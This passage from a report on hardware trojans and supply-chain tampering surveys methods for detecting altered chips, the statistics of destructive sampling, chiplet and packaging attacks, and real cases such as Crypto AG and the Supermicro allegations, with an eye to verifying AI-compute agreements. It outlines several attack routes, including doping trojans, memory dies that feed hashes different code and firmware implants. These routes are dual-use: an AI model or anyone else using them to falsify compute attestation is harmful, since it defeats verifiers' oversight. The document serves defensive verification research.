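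Sugawara and colleagues tested this on a 180-nanometre chip. It contained no trojan, but its cells used the same trick to hide their functions from reverse engineers. A transistor's contact area and the larger region around it, called the well, can each have either type of doping. The four combinations each had a different brightness under the electron microscope, but looked almost the same under an optical microscope.

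The inspector also has to photograph the contact layer. Telling all four combinations apart takes up to four times the magnification. At four times, each picture covers a sixteenth of the area, so the inspector needs 16 times as many. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that a small AES encryption circuit on their process would take 77 pictures at the lower magnification, so it could take up to about 1,200 at the higher one.

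It is less clear whether this works on a modern chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) says that advanced imaging can reveal doping trojans in theory, but that doing so is extremely difficult in practice for large designs on the latest processes. *CRESS* (2026), which rates attacks of this kind, repeats Becker and colleagues' claim that electron microscopes cannot detect the change. That claim holds only for ordinary images, and *CRESS* itself lists passive voltage contrast as a countermeasure.

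Some evidence comes from a much finer process. DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025), in *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, use voltage contrast from the back of the chip to locate the wells. They have to do this early, because a later etching step removes the transistors. But Sugawara and colleagues also distinguished the doping of the contact areas, which a trojan could change without altering the wells. Nobody appears to have shown that voltage contrast would find such a change at 10 nanometres.

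### Tests that leave the chip intact

Electrical tests are cheap enough to run on every chip. The inspector needs a trustworthy design to determine the expected outputs, but doesn't need a known-good chip, which is one already known to be free of trojans. The tests' main weakness is that they can miss a dormant trojan such as A2.

Side-channel tests measure a chip's power draw, magnetic field or other physical signals as it runs. Extra circuitry can change this fingerprint even if the trojan's payload never activates. The inspector usually compares the fingerprint with that of a known-good chip, which is hard to obtain when the suspected fab made all of them. An inspector could instead fingerprint a few of the chips and then take them apart. If microscopy shows that they match the layout, their fingerprints can serve as the reference for the rest, though this reference is only as reliable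 as the microscopy.

In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022) tried to detect trojans without a known-good chip to compare against. They laid a thin diamond on an opened chip. Defects in the diamond glow differently depending on the magnetic field produced by the chip's currents, so a camera could record those currents as an image of 600 by 600 pixels, each about 6 micrometres wide. A neural network reduced each image to a few numbers, and a clustering program sorted the images into groups without being told which ones came from circuits with a trojan.

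The method detected trojans whose triggers made up as little as 0.5 percent of the circuit's logic. That is still large compared with the trojans in the previous section, such as A2, whose trigger took up about 0.0006 percent of its chip's area. Ashok and colleagues excluded analog and doping trojans from their tests, and they used reprogrammable chips as stand-ins for manufactured ones. Clustering also works only if the batch contains both altered and unaltered chips, so it fails if the fab altered all of them in the same way.

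Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so an infrared camera can look into a chip through its back. The light's wavelength, around a micrometre, is too long to show the details of a small logic cell. An inspector could still compare the chip's general arrangement with its layout or a known-good chip, and might notice a substitute or a large added block. Dorschel and colleagues mention proposals to build optical markers into the cells so that each type stands out under infrared light. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) proposes a related method, laser logic state imaging, for finding dormant trojans.

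X-ray ptychography offers much finer detail. Levi and Aeppli (2022), who helped develop the technique, describe it in *The Naked Chip*. An X-ray beam passes through a small spot on the chip, and the metal wiring scatters it into an interference pattern. The scan repeats this over many overlapping spots and from many angles. Software then calculates the three-dimensional structure that best fits all the patterns.

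For their first demonstration, published in 2017, the developers bought a 22-nanometre Intel processor for about $50 and cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide. They later scanned parts of 16-nanometre chips without cutting them, by tilting each chip in the beam. In one test they put a small flaw into the design file for the lowest wiring layer, and the difference between the file and the X-ray image was obvious.

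The beam comes from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Scanning a square 0.3 millimetres on a side at 500-nanometre resolution took 30 hours. At 19 nanometres, an area 40 micrometres wide took 60 hours. At that rate, one square centimetre would take more than 400 years. Levi and Aeppli hope that better X-ray sources and optics will eventually supply 10,000 times as much X-ray light. If scanning speed rose in proportion, the square centimetre would take about two weeks.

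| Method | Does the chip survive? | What the inspector compares it with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical tests | Yes | Outputs expected from the design | Dormant trojans |
| Side-channel tests | Yes, though some require an opened package | Usually a known-good chip | Very small trojans |
| Infrared imaging | Yes | Layout or a known-good chip | Too coarse for single cells |
| X-ray ptychography | Yes, unless the inspector cuts out a sample | Layout | Needs a synchrotron, very slow |
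| Electron microscopy | No | Layout | Lookalike cells, doping |
| Voltage contrast | No | Layout, including doping | Up to 16 times as many images |

The imaging methods don't strictly need a known-good chip, but they all need a trustworthy reference. Even with a correct layout, the inspector has to know what each cell type should look like. *EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022) proposes placing one example of every cell type in unused space on the chip. The inspector would test these examples electrically, then photograph them and compare all the other cells against the pictures.

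### The finest processes so far

The smallest node with published counts of detected and missed changes appears to be 28 nanometres, in work by Puschner and colleagues. Researchers have taken apart and imaged chips from finer processes, but not to look for hidden changes.

The finest process studied with destructive methods is the 10-nanometre node, which DiBattista and colleagues worked on. They thin the silicon to less than 5 micrometres, remove the remaining silicon with a gas, and strip the wiring with a beam of argon ions, photographing the layers as they go. They say chips at 10 nanometres and below are particularly challenging because the structures and layers are so small.

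X-rays have been used to image a chip made on a slightly finer process, the 7-nanometre node. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that Tomas Aidukas and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. They replaced one long exposure with short bursts, which let them correct for a wobble in the beam. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce to one.

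Anthony Levi, who also worked on this research, told USC Viterbi in *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) that there was "no real barrier" to offering even finer imaging as a service. Progress since then looks slower than this developer's forecast. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), from the same collaboration, still gives the resolution as 4 nanometres. It also says that the image came from computed tomography, the version of the technique that had required cutting a cylinder out of the Intel processor. Imaging such a small sample sharply is still far from searching a whole chip. Another group got below 8 nanometres in *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026), but on a standard test pattern rather than a chip.

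Inspectors without a synchrotron get far less detail. According to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), commercial X-ray scanners for chips typically resolve 300 nanometres to a micrometre, and the industry has no good way to image chips quickly, in-house and without damage at resolutions finer than 500 nanometres. Inspectors would therefore still have to destroy samples to verify a leading-edge accelerator.

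### How many chips to inspect

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so the chips an inspector has examined are never the ones that go into service. The inspector has to judge the rest from a random sample. If a share p of a large batch is altered, the chance that n random picks contain no altered chip is

(1 − p)^n.

For a 95 percent chance of picking at least one, this has to be 0.05 or less, which gives

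n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The last column of the table shows how long one microscope would need if every chip took 36 hours, as the 28-nanometre chip did.

| Share of chips altered | Chips to inspect | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | About 6 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | About 15 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 12 years |

These numbers assume that the inspector always recognises an altered chip. If the inspector recognises one only with probability s, the sensitivity, then s × p replaces p in the formula. If 1 percent of chips are altered, the inspector needs 332 chips at 90 percent sensitivity instead of 299, and 598 at 50 percent, the blue team's detection rate for replaced cells at 28 nanometres.

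The formula also assumes that each altered chip gives an independent chance of finding the trojan. That is reasonable if dust or a poor image caused the miss. If the attacker used two cells that look identical, s is zero and inspecting more chips does not help.

Sampling works best when the cheating state needs many altered chips. To hide a large training run, it would probably have to falsify reports from a large share of its accelerators, and inspecting a few dozen chips could reveal the changes. A small set of monitoring devices is harder to check. If one of 50 network taps is altered, an inspector would have to take apart 48 to have a 95 percent chance of including it.

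### One altered mask or two

How many chips are altered depends largely on how the fab inserted the trojan. A fab uses a mask to print the same pattern many times on every wafer, so anything added to the mask's pattern appears in every chip made from it. If all the chips come from that mask, p is 100 percent, and an inspector whose method can recognise the change needs only one chip. If the same model is on general sale, anyone who buys one can inspect it.

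Small chips are an exception, because a mask often carries many copies of a small chip side by side, and an attacker could alter only one of them. With a hundred copies on the mask, 1 percent of the chips would contain the trojan, and the inspector would again need to examine 299.

A fab that wants to alter only some chips needs a second version of at least one mask to use on some of the wafers. *CRESS* points out that a doping trojan requires a change to only one mask. Ashok and colleagues describe a foundry that does this with smart cards for bank logins, because a few altered cards could be worth more than the extra mask costs. The alternative is to make the altered chips separately and swap them for genuine ones after the inspection.

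A fab could alter every chip or only some of them, and the two strategies call for different searches. If the change is in a shared mask, taking apart and imaging one or two chips can expose it, but clustering chips by fingerprint would miss it because all the fingerprints would be alike. If only some chips are altered, a small sample may contain none of them, but an inspector who fingerprints every chip can compare altered chips with unaltered ones. Using both methods would make it harder for the fab to avoid detection by choosing how many chips to alter. They would still miss a trojan that is too small to detect in the fingerprint and invisible in the images.

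Inspecting several chips can also reduce the work caused by false alarms. A change in a shared mask appears at the same place in every chip, while dust falls in different places, so an inspector could start with the alarms that recur at the same place.

A random sample is useful only if the fab cannot predict or influence it. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, workshop notes on the forum of the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, outlines one procedure. The manufacturer publicly registers every chip in a batch, and a random number that anyone can verify determines which chips go to a laboratory. A second draw assigns the remaining chips to buyers, so the manufacturer cannot steer altered ones to a particular customer. The manufacturer could also include some deliberately altered chips and reveal them afterwards, to catch laboratories that don't inspect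 the chips properly.

The participants did not finish a protocol. One unsolved problem is how to confirm a laboratory's report of a trojan. The inspection destroys the chip, so nobody can repeat it from the start or use the chip's secret key to verify which chip it was. The notes suggest marking the silicon, keeping part of the chip or doing the analysis in public. Rival states that inspect chips together would need to solve the same problem, because a false accusation could be as useful to one of them as a hidden trojan.

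## Tampering in packaging, assembly and shipment

A chip can match its layout when it leaves the fab and still reach the data center altered. In between, workers cut the wafer into dies (bare chips), then test them, package them, load their keys, mount them on boards and ship them. An attacker at these stages often needs to know less about the design than one at the fab, and may also know which customer will get the altered part.

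### After the wafer is finished

Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on secure chips, estimates that as many as ten parties may have access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery. *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits*, an Intel white paper (Areno, 2020), lists 19 kinds of attack across a chip's life, many of which could be carried out at these late stages.

An attacker could swap a part for another that looks the same and does the same job but has an extra function. Areno expects that such a part might be detectable from its power draw or speed once someone switches it on. It would easily pass a stage with only visual inspection. An attacker could also leave the genuine die in place and add a second one to the package, or add a small chip to the board, as was alleged of Supermicro servers in 2018.

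An added die is far larger than the trojans described earlier, so an X-ray of the package would probably show it. A swapped die is harder to spot because it sits where a die belongs, so an inspector would have to open the package and examine the circuitry.

Other attacks need no added components. A tester could falsify results to hide a trojan, and whoever sets the chip's configuration fuses could leave a debugging mode open. Whoever loads the private key could choose a weak one or keep a copy, and anyone with a copy of an attestation key can forge reports without a trojan. Areno also describes overproduction, in which a factory secretly makes extra parts. If an extra part carries the same key as a legitimate one, an attacker could modify it and swap it for the legitimate one.

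Flashbots prefers chips that generate their own keys, as late as possible, so that people who handled the chips earlier are less of a threat. Under an AI agreement, the verifier would probably want to be present when the keys are generated, because the prover operates the chips. Once the verifier has registered the public key, swapping the attestation chip in transit becomes difficult, since a substitute would lack the private key. This doesn't protect the parts around the attestation chip unless the chip can check them.

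According to a task force of the Defense Science Board (2017), which advises the US Department of Defense, attackers can reach the ordinary commercial supply chain most easily, but they can't predict where a particular part will end up. A supply chain built for one weapon is harder to enter, but an attacker who gets in knows what the part will do. The task force considered replacement parts the most attractive target. They often come from less closely supervised sellers, and public requests for them can reveal which part goes into which system.

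An attacker would know the purpose and destination of network taps made for an AI agreement and of spare accelerators ordered for a declared data center, and could therefore alter only those units. A packaging company or shipper can do this without the second mask that a fab would need, and a small random sample could easily miss the altered units.

### Memory stacks and chiplets

An AI accelerator is usually several dies in one package. In Nvidia's H100, the main die sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that contains the wiring between them. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the main die and the interposer and joins the parts, though it outsources some assembly of such packages to specialist companies. Nearly all high-bandwidth memory comes from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron.

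Some newer accelerators also split the processor into multiple dies. Nvidia's B200 has two large processor dies, while AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies on top of four others that carry data between them. Dies designed to work together this way are called chiplets. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) says that one company currently designs nearly all the chiplets in a package and a second manufactures them. The paper predicts that designers will soon buy chiplets from several vendors.

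This kind of packaging gives more companies access to the inside of an accelerator. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that a package of chiplets from different vendors is, for the most part, only as secure as its least secure chiplet. Buying everything from one company avoids that problem, but that company then supplies both the dies and the wires that connect them.

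Each memory stack has a base die at the bottom that passes data between the memory and the accelerator. A trojan in this die could copy or change the data. In principle, it could return approved code when the accelerator computes a hash and different code when the accelerator runs it. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

Encrypting the memory and checking its integrity would make such an attack much harder, but Nvidia leaves the H100's high-bandwidth memory unencrypted even in the mode meant to protect confidential data, because the connections inside the package are hard to tap. That difficulty is a reasonable defence against a data center employee with a probe, but not against a company that makes or assembles the parts.

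### Research on chiplets and interposers

Williams and colleagues review what a trojan in one chiplet could do to the others, drawing mainly on their own earlier work. Chiplets that share memory keep temporary copies of data and exchange messages to keep those copies consistent. The operating system doesn't see the messages, and the messages don't enforce its rules on who may use which memory. A trojan in the circuit that handles them could attack in four steps:

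1. It listens to the traffic and picks an address in memory that its own chiplet may not use.
2. It requests exclusive ownership of that address, which makes the other chiplets discard their copies.
3. It collects their acknowledgements.
4. It writes a false value to the main memory.

The messages follow the protocol, so nothing in the system raises an alarm.

One proposed defence is an interposer that contains its own circuits and checks every message against a list of permissions. Such an interposer can use an old process, such as 65 or 90 nanometres, so a government could realistically have it made at a trusted domestic fab. In a 64-core processor design, the checks slowed standard test programs by about 4 percent on average. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) also recommends putting the trusted functions in the interposer.

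This would help only partly with attestation. The interposer checks messages between chiplets, so it would not detect a trojan that weakens the random number generator inside an attestation chiplet. The arrangement also depends on the interposer coming from a more trustworthy fab than the chiplets, but TSMC makes both the main die and the interposer of the H100.

Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2025), in *ChipletQuake*, tried to detect tampering from inside the package. In their method, one trusted chiplet draws current at many frequencies from the power supply that the dies share, and measures the tiny voltage changes that result. Every circuit on that supply affects those changes, even when idle, so the measurements form a fingerprint of the package.

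They tested this on an AMD device with three reprogrammable chiplets. On the chiplet next to the trusted one, they placed an encryption circuit, first without a trojan and then with one that leaks the key through power consumption. The fingerprints clearly differed after 500 measurements of each version, while two sets of measurements from the clean version matched. The method also detected when the number of interposer connections in use changed from 129 to 133.

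The group made these changes by reprogramming the device, without altering any silicon. Like most side-channel tests, the method also needs a known-good reference, so it might reveal a change made during shipment but would miss a trojan already present when the reference was recorded. It is also unclear how well the method would work with a reference from a different copy of the same product, since no two copies are exactly alike.

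*InterPUF* (2026) proposes a way to authenticate chiplets through the interposer, using small manufacturing variations that are unique to each part. So far it exists only in simulation. It could detect a chiplet swapped after registration, but it would still accept one that the fab altered before registration.

A malicious die may not need a normal data connection to its neighbours. *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026) points to earlier research on covert channels between dies in one package, and to methods of probing chiplets without touching them.

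### Intercepted network equipment

The best-documented cases of tampering in shipment outside the laboratory come from the US National Security Agency. A June 2010 article from an internal newsletter, leaked by Edward Snowden, describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to its targets. Staff took them to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repacked them and sent them on. Glenn Greenwald published the article in *No Place to Hide* (2014), with photographs of staff opening a Cisco box.

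The agency only needed access to the package for a while, not control of the design or the factory. The article doesn't describe how each implant worked, but an agency catalogue that Der Spiegel published in December 2013 included both added hardware and altered firmware. Areno lists the Cisco case under replaced firmware. In one case from the newsletter, the implant took several months to contact the agency.

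The practice stayed secret for at least three and a half years after the article, until a leak exposed it. No target is publicly known to have found an implant before then. Cisco denied any involvement, and in 2015 its security chief said the company sometimes shipped equipment to unrelated addresses to make interception harder.

A verifier that sends network taps to a rival's data center would face the same risk. Its staff could accompany the taps, but the prover would want time alone with the devices to check for espionage equipment.

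### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970, the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed the arrangement in February 2020, using internal histories from both agencies.

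Because the agencies owned the company, they controlled the design as well as the sales. Experts from the National Security Agency helped design encryption methods that looked strong but that the agencies could break. Comparing a machine with its design would not have revealed the weakness, because it was part of the design.

The secret lasted about 50 years, despite several warnings. In 1977, the company dismissed an engineer who had apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines. In 1992, Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen and held him for nine months. The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the National Security Agency had rigged the machines, but many governments kept buying them. A Swiss parliamentary investigation later found that the Swiss intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company.

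This case is a warning about monitoring devices from a neutral supplier. Switzerland's neutrality was part of the company's appeal, and its customers had no reliable way to find out who owned it.

### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers used by members of the armed group Hezbollah exploded across Lebanon. Handheld radios exploded the next day. The two attacks killed more than 30 people and injured around 3,000. In November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the pager operation.

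The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said BAC Consulting, a Budapest company, had made them under licence. The Hungarian government said BAC had no factory in Hungary. The New York Times, citing intelligence officers, reported that BAC was an Israeli front. If so, Israel controlled the manufacture and sale of the pagers and didn't need to intercept a shipment. Public accounts still leave parts of this supply chain unclear.

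Reuters reported that each pager's battery pack contained a thin sheet of plastic explosive between its two cells, and a detonator without the usual metal parts. Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport-style scanners when it received them and found nothing suspicious. The pagers were in use for about seven months before the explosions revealed the tampering. According to the Washington Post, the radios had been in use since 2015, and Israel had used them to eavesdrop for years.

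The known alteration was to the battery pack rather than a chip's circuitry, so this was not a hardware trojan. But it shows that a state can act as the supplier, and that a customer can suspect tampering, inspect the goods and still miss it.

### The ProASIC3 finding

In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a reprogrammable chip with military uses. Actel had designed the chip, and another American company, Microsemi, had since bought Actel. They found undocumented commands in the chip's test interface and analyzed the chip's power consumption to recover the secret key that unlocked those commands. Someone with the key could read or change the configuration a customer had loaded.

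Microsemi denied designing any feature to bypass its customers' security. It said the chip had an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, which was disabled in the chips it shipped and required the customer's passcode.

Chips often have such functions. Jason Oberg of the security company Cycuity says in the Semiconductor Engineering article that a chip may have an open mode for manufacturing and a locked mode for normal use. An attacker who can switch the open mode back on can use it as a backdoor.

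The ProASIC3 function was hidden from users and clearly deliberate, but its purpose is disputed, and there is no public evidence that a fab changed the layout it received. The finding therefore doesn't meet the definition of a hardware trojan, and it provides little evidence about foundries. The function looks more like a designer's badly protected access function, whether or not anyone intended to misuse it.

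Some researchers classify it differently. *ATTRITION* (2022) mentions a "backdoor" in a military-grade chip, almost certainly this one, as an example of a trojan that researchers have discovered or demonstrated in silicon. The same passage also lists Becker and colleagues' doping trojan, which existed only in simulation.

Who can use the function matters more to a verifier than why the designer added it. A prover that learned the key to such a function in an attestation chip could exploit it even if the designer had added it only for testing.

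### Has a foundry ever inserted a trojan?

Several sources state that nobody has publicly documented a trojan in real use, but their claims differ in scope. Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote in January 2023 about hardware trojans in general. Schneier (2018), in *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level*, quotes a similar statement from Becker and colleagues' work on doping. *Communications of the ACM* makes a narrower claim, that nobody appears to have used the University of Michigan's analog trojan outside the laboratory.

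John Hallman of Siemens EDA, which makes chip design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that there are "no documented cases" of malicious backdoors in hardware. He called this "the party line" and said that people who work on hardware are much less open than those who work on software.

These statements support the narrow claim that there is no publicly confirmed case of a foundry inserting a trojan. They come from people who know the field, but none is based on a systematic search, and outsiders can't check classified records.

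Some evidence also suggests that incidents go unpublished. The Defense Science Board's task force saw cases that "may have been unsuccessful attacks" on important weapons through malicious insertion. It published no details, so whether any involved a fab is unknown. It wrote that evidence of successful insertion in US weapons was scarce. Its two main confirmed commercial examples, Volkswagen's emissions cheating and hidden code in Juniper's network equipment, both involved software.

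The task force also found large gaps in reporting. Rules that required many contractors to report counterfeit parts didn't cover hardware trojans, and no office was responsible for collecting and analyzing reports of supply-chain attacks. Some companies were thought to avoid reporting even counterfeits to protect their reputations. Someone who noticed a trojan's effects might also mistake them for a design error. These findings date from 2017, and the rules may have changed since.

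Many trojans would probably go unnoticed. The US National Academies, in *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019), thought inspectors were unlikely to find one altered transistor among a billion on a chip.

How much the silence proves depends on how likely a real case would be to become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a probability q that a foundry has inserted a trojan, and a probability d that the public would have heard about it by now. After hearing nothing, they should revise q to

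q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

If q is 20 percent and d is 80 percent, the revised probability is about 5 percent. If d is only 10 percent, it is still about 18 percent. (The figures are only illustrations.)

The known spying operations suggest that d is fairly low. Leaked documents revealed the interceptions and the ownership of Crypto AG, and the tampering with the pagers became known when they exploded. A trojan in a fab might involve fewer people than any of these operations, and a state that used it to falsify reports would have no reason to reveal it.

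There are also good reasons to think such trojans are rare. The task force concluded that exploiting existing flaws may be the cheapest and least risky way to attack a weapon. Matthew Hicks, who worked on the Michigan trojan, told Semiconductor Engineering that adding a trojan to design code is much easier than adding one at a foundry, and he expects attackers to try the design code first. A commercial foundry would risk losing its customers if one of them found a trojan.

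These reasons would carry less weight under a strict AI agreement that closed off the easier attacks.

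## The 2018 reports of implants in Supermicro servers

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Chinese military had hidden tiny chips in servers made by Supermicro, an American company. The report remains the best-known allegation that a state tampered with computers at the factory. Bloomberg has never retracted it, and nobody has publicly shown one of the chips. Such implants are technically possible, but there is little public evidence that these existed. Even if they did, they were chips added to servers, not hardware trojans inserted at a fab.

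### What Bloomberg alleged

Supermicro makes motherboards, the main circuit boards of servers, and relied on factories in China to build many of them. Bloomberg's sources said that attackers added the chips to the boards during manufacture, according to *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware* (Meyer, 2018). The chips reportedly looked like signal conditioning couplers, which are small, unremarkable components. They could reportedly alter a server's operating system and let spies control the machine remotely.

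Bloomberg reported that agents of a People's Liberation Army unit used bribes and threats to make managers at Supermicro's subcontractors change the board design. In one case, the chip was reportedly thin enough to fit between the layers of the board.

The report claimed that two large customers, Amazon and Apple, had found the chips. Security testers reportedly discovered them while examining servers from Elemental, a video-compression company that Amazon bought in 2015, and Apple reportedly found them on its own Supermicro boards the same year. The report also claimed that the altered servers reached almost 30 companies, Defense Department data centers and the CIA's drone operations. By its account, US intelligence had warned the White House of the plan in 2014, but the FBI issued no public warning, partly because it didn't know who the targets were.

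Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources, including six current and former senior national security officials, three people at Apple and two at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story* (Fleishman, 2018) quotes Bloomberg's statement that the 17 "confirmed the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks". It is unclear from this statement how many of them had seen a chip rather than only heard about one.

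### The denials

Apple (2018) denied the story in unusual detail. It said that it had never found a malicious chip in any server, had never contacted the FBI about one and was not under a gag order. It also disputed particulars, such as the number of Supermicro servers that held data from Topsy, a company it owned, which it put at about 2,000 rather than 7,000. Its best guess was that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident, in which Apple found an infected software driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory and concluded that the infection was accidental.

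Amazon's denial was equally specific. AWS's security chief, Steve Schmidt, wrote in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek's Erroneous Article* that Amazon had commissioned only one outside security assessment of Elemental, which found no modified hardware. He also denied Bloomberg's report that Amazon had found altered boards in a Beijing data center. He said Amazon had transferred its Chinese hardware to a local partner because new Chinese regulations required it, not to get rid of altered boards.

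Supermicro said it had never found malicious chips in its products and that no customer or government agency had told it of any. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called on Bloomberg to retract the story, apparently the first time Apple had publicly asked for a retraction. Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, also called for a retraction, according to CRN's *AWS CEO Jassy*.

The British and American cyber agencies cautiously supported the companies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's assessments, as Faulconbridge and Menn (2018) reported in *UK cyber security agency backs Apple, Amazon China hack denials*. The US Department of Homeland Security used almost the same words a day later, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. Neither agency claimed to have examined any servers. The department's statement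 may carry little weight, because people familiar with FBI counterintelligence investigations said it may not take part in them, according to ITPro Today's *U.S. Agency Backs Tech Firms Denying China Hacked Their Systems*.

Supermicro (2021) lists comments made in 2018 by other officials, who were better placed to know. Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, said "we've seen no evidence" that anyone had manipulated Supermicro's products. The National Security Agency was "befuddled" by the report and could not corroborate it. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, stopped short of denying the report and only advised officials to "be careful what you read".

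### The doubts of a quoted expert

Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security, was one of the few people Bloomberg named. He had explained in general how implants work but knew nothing about this case. Gruber (2018) published part of a podcast interview in which FitzPatrick said the technical details in the article seemed to come from his conversations with the reporter. He found it strange that the anonymous sources had apparently confirmed everything he had described as a theoretical possibility.

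He had also told the reporter before publication that the attack didn't make sense to him. In an excerpt in MacSurfer's *Source warned Bloomberg off the Apple spy chip story*, he says there were many easier ways to get the same access through hardware, firmware or software, and that the approach would not scale.

FitzPatrick's unease is a good reason to distrust the technical details, but weaker evidence that nothing happened. There are only so many sensible ways to build such an implant, so an accurate description of a real one might well resemble his. A reporter could also have used an expert's explanation to fill gaps in what less technical sources remembered. An article on Securing Hardware takes roughly this view, expressing confidence both that there was "some truth to the story" and that details had been lost in translation.

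### The outside examination

In December 2018, Supermicro (2018) told customers that an outside investigations firm had tested a representative sample of its motherboards and found no malicious hardware. The sample included the type of board shown in Bloomberg's article, boards bought by companies named in the article, and more recent boards. Supermicro did not release the firm's name or report (Fortune, 2018). A person familiar with the work told Menn (2018) that the firm was Nardello & Co., and that it had also checked software and design files and had found no unauthorised parts or signals.

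This is useful evidence against a change to every board of a given type. It says much less about an attack on selected customers. Supermicro paid for the examination and didn't publish the size of the sample. If the firm tested 20 boards and one board in a hundred had an implant, there was an 82 percent chance that it saw none. (The real numbers are unknown.)

It is also unclear whether the firm examined servers that Apple and Amazon had used. Supermicro's letter mentions boards "purchased by" companies in the article, while Menn's source spoke of versions sold to Apple and Amazon. Testing boards of the same version from a warehouse would not reveal an implant added only to one customer's order. Clean design files at Supermicro would not rule out a change at a subcontractor either.

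### What the 2021 follow-up changed

In February 2021, Bloomberg published a follow-up, *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021), which presented the 2018 report as one part of a longer story in which US officials investigated and tried to manage repeated Chinese tampering with Supermicro's products. In a passage quoted by Schneier on Security's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021), fourteen former law enforcement and intelligence officials said that the FBI began monitoring the communications of a small group of Supermicro workers around 2012, using warrants.

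The follow-up described three incidents, which Vumetric (2021) summarises:

- In 2010, the Defense Department found that thousands of its computers were sending military network data to China, because of code hidden in the chips that control a server's startup.
- In 2014, Intel found that a Chinese hacking group had entered its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
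- In 2015, the FBI issued a warning to several companies. According to Bloomberg, it concerned an extra chip hidden in one manufacturer's servers.

Only the third resembles the 2018 allegation. The first concerns altered firmware and the second concerns software.

Bloomberg also quoted named sources. Mukul Kumar, a former security chief at the chip company Altera, said he had received the FBI's warning about an added chip. Mike Janke, an investor in security companies, said that two companies he advised had helped the government examine altered boards. These accounts are more substantial than anonymous remarks, and Janke's implies that boards with the implant exist. But both men were repeating what others had told them, and neither produced a board.

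Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, criticised this reliance on secondhand and anonymous accounts. He pointed out that Bloomberg did not try to strengthen its claims about Apple and Amazon, and mentioned them only as companies that had demanded a retraction. He also asked why no spy chip had turned up in public since 2018. Matt Tait, a security researcher at the University of Texas, argued that Bloomberg should not have run such a big story without documents, given so many blunt denials.

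Supermicro called the new report "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations". It said the government had never contacted it about the supposed investigations, and that several of the agencies involved were still using its products. The National Security Agency stood by its 2018 comments and said it could not confirm that the newly described incident had occurred.

In its reply, Supermicro said that an Intel employee had once raised a question that it could not verify, and that it took precautions anyway. It also said that it had long since replaced the update site described in Bloomberg's article with a more secure one. These statements do not confirm that the site delivered malware, but they suggest that Bloomberg's account of the 2014 incident had some basis.

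### Whether such an implant could work

Many servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators control the machine remotely, even when its main processor is off. The BMC loads its firmware from a separate memory chip. An implant on the connection between the two could change the firmware as it loads and so give an attacker control of the BMC and, through it, the server.

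Bloomberg's illustrations fit this idea. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack* describes the pictured part as a six-contact chip in a package of about 1 by 2 millimetres, like those used for capacitors. An animation placed it in an empty spot between the BMC and what was probably its firmware memory. That is the right place for such an attack, but the animation may have been an artist's concept. If so, the position shows only that the artist or the reporters had good technical advice.

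To find out whether the implant Bloomberg described was feasible, security researcher Trammell Hudson built a working demonstration and presented it at a hacker conference in his talk *Modchips of the State*. He began by saying that he knew neither Bloomberg's sources nor whether the allegations were true. In the conference abstract, he called a hardware supply-chain attack "definitely possible". He also found ways to reach the BMC that would not necessarily produce network traffic a defender could easily recognise.

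Hudson's chip was slightly larger than the resistor it was meant to resemble, and he connected it with external wires. According to TechSpot's *Hobbyists can plant hidden spy chips on motherboards for $200*, he thought that anyone with access to a fab could do better and remain undetected. Such an attacker could order a custom chip small enough to pass for an ordinary part.

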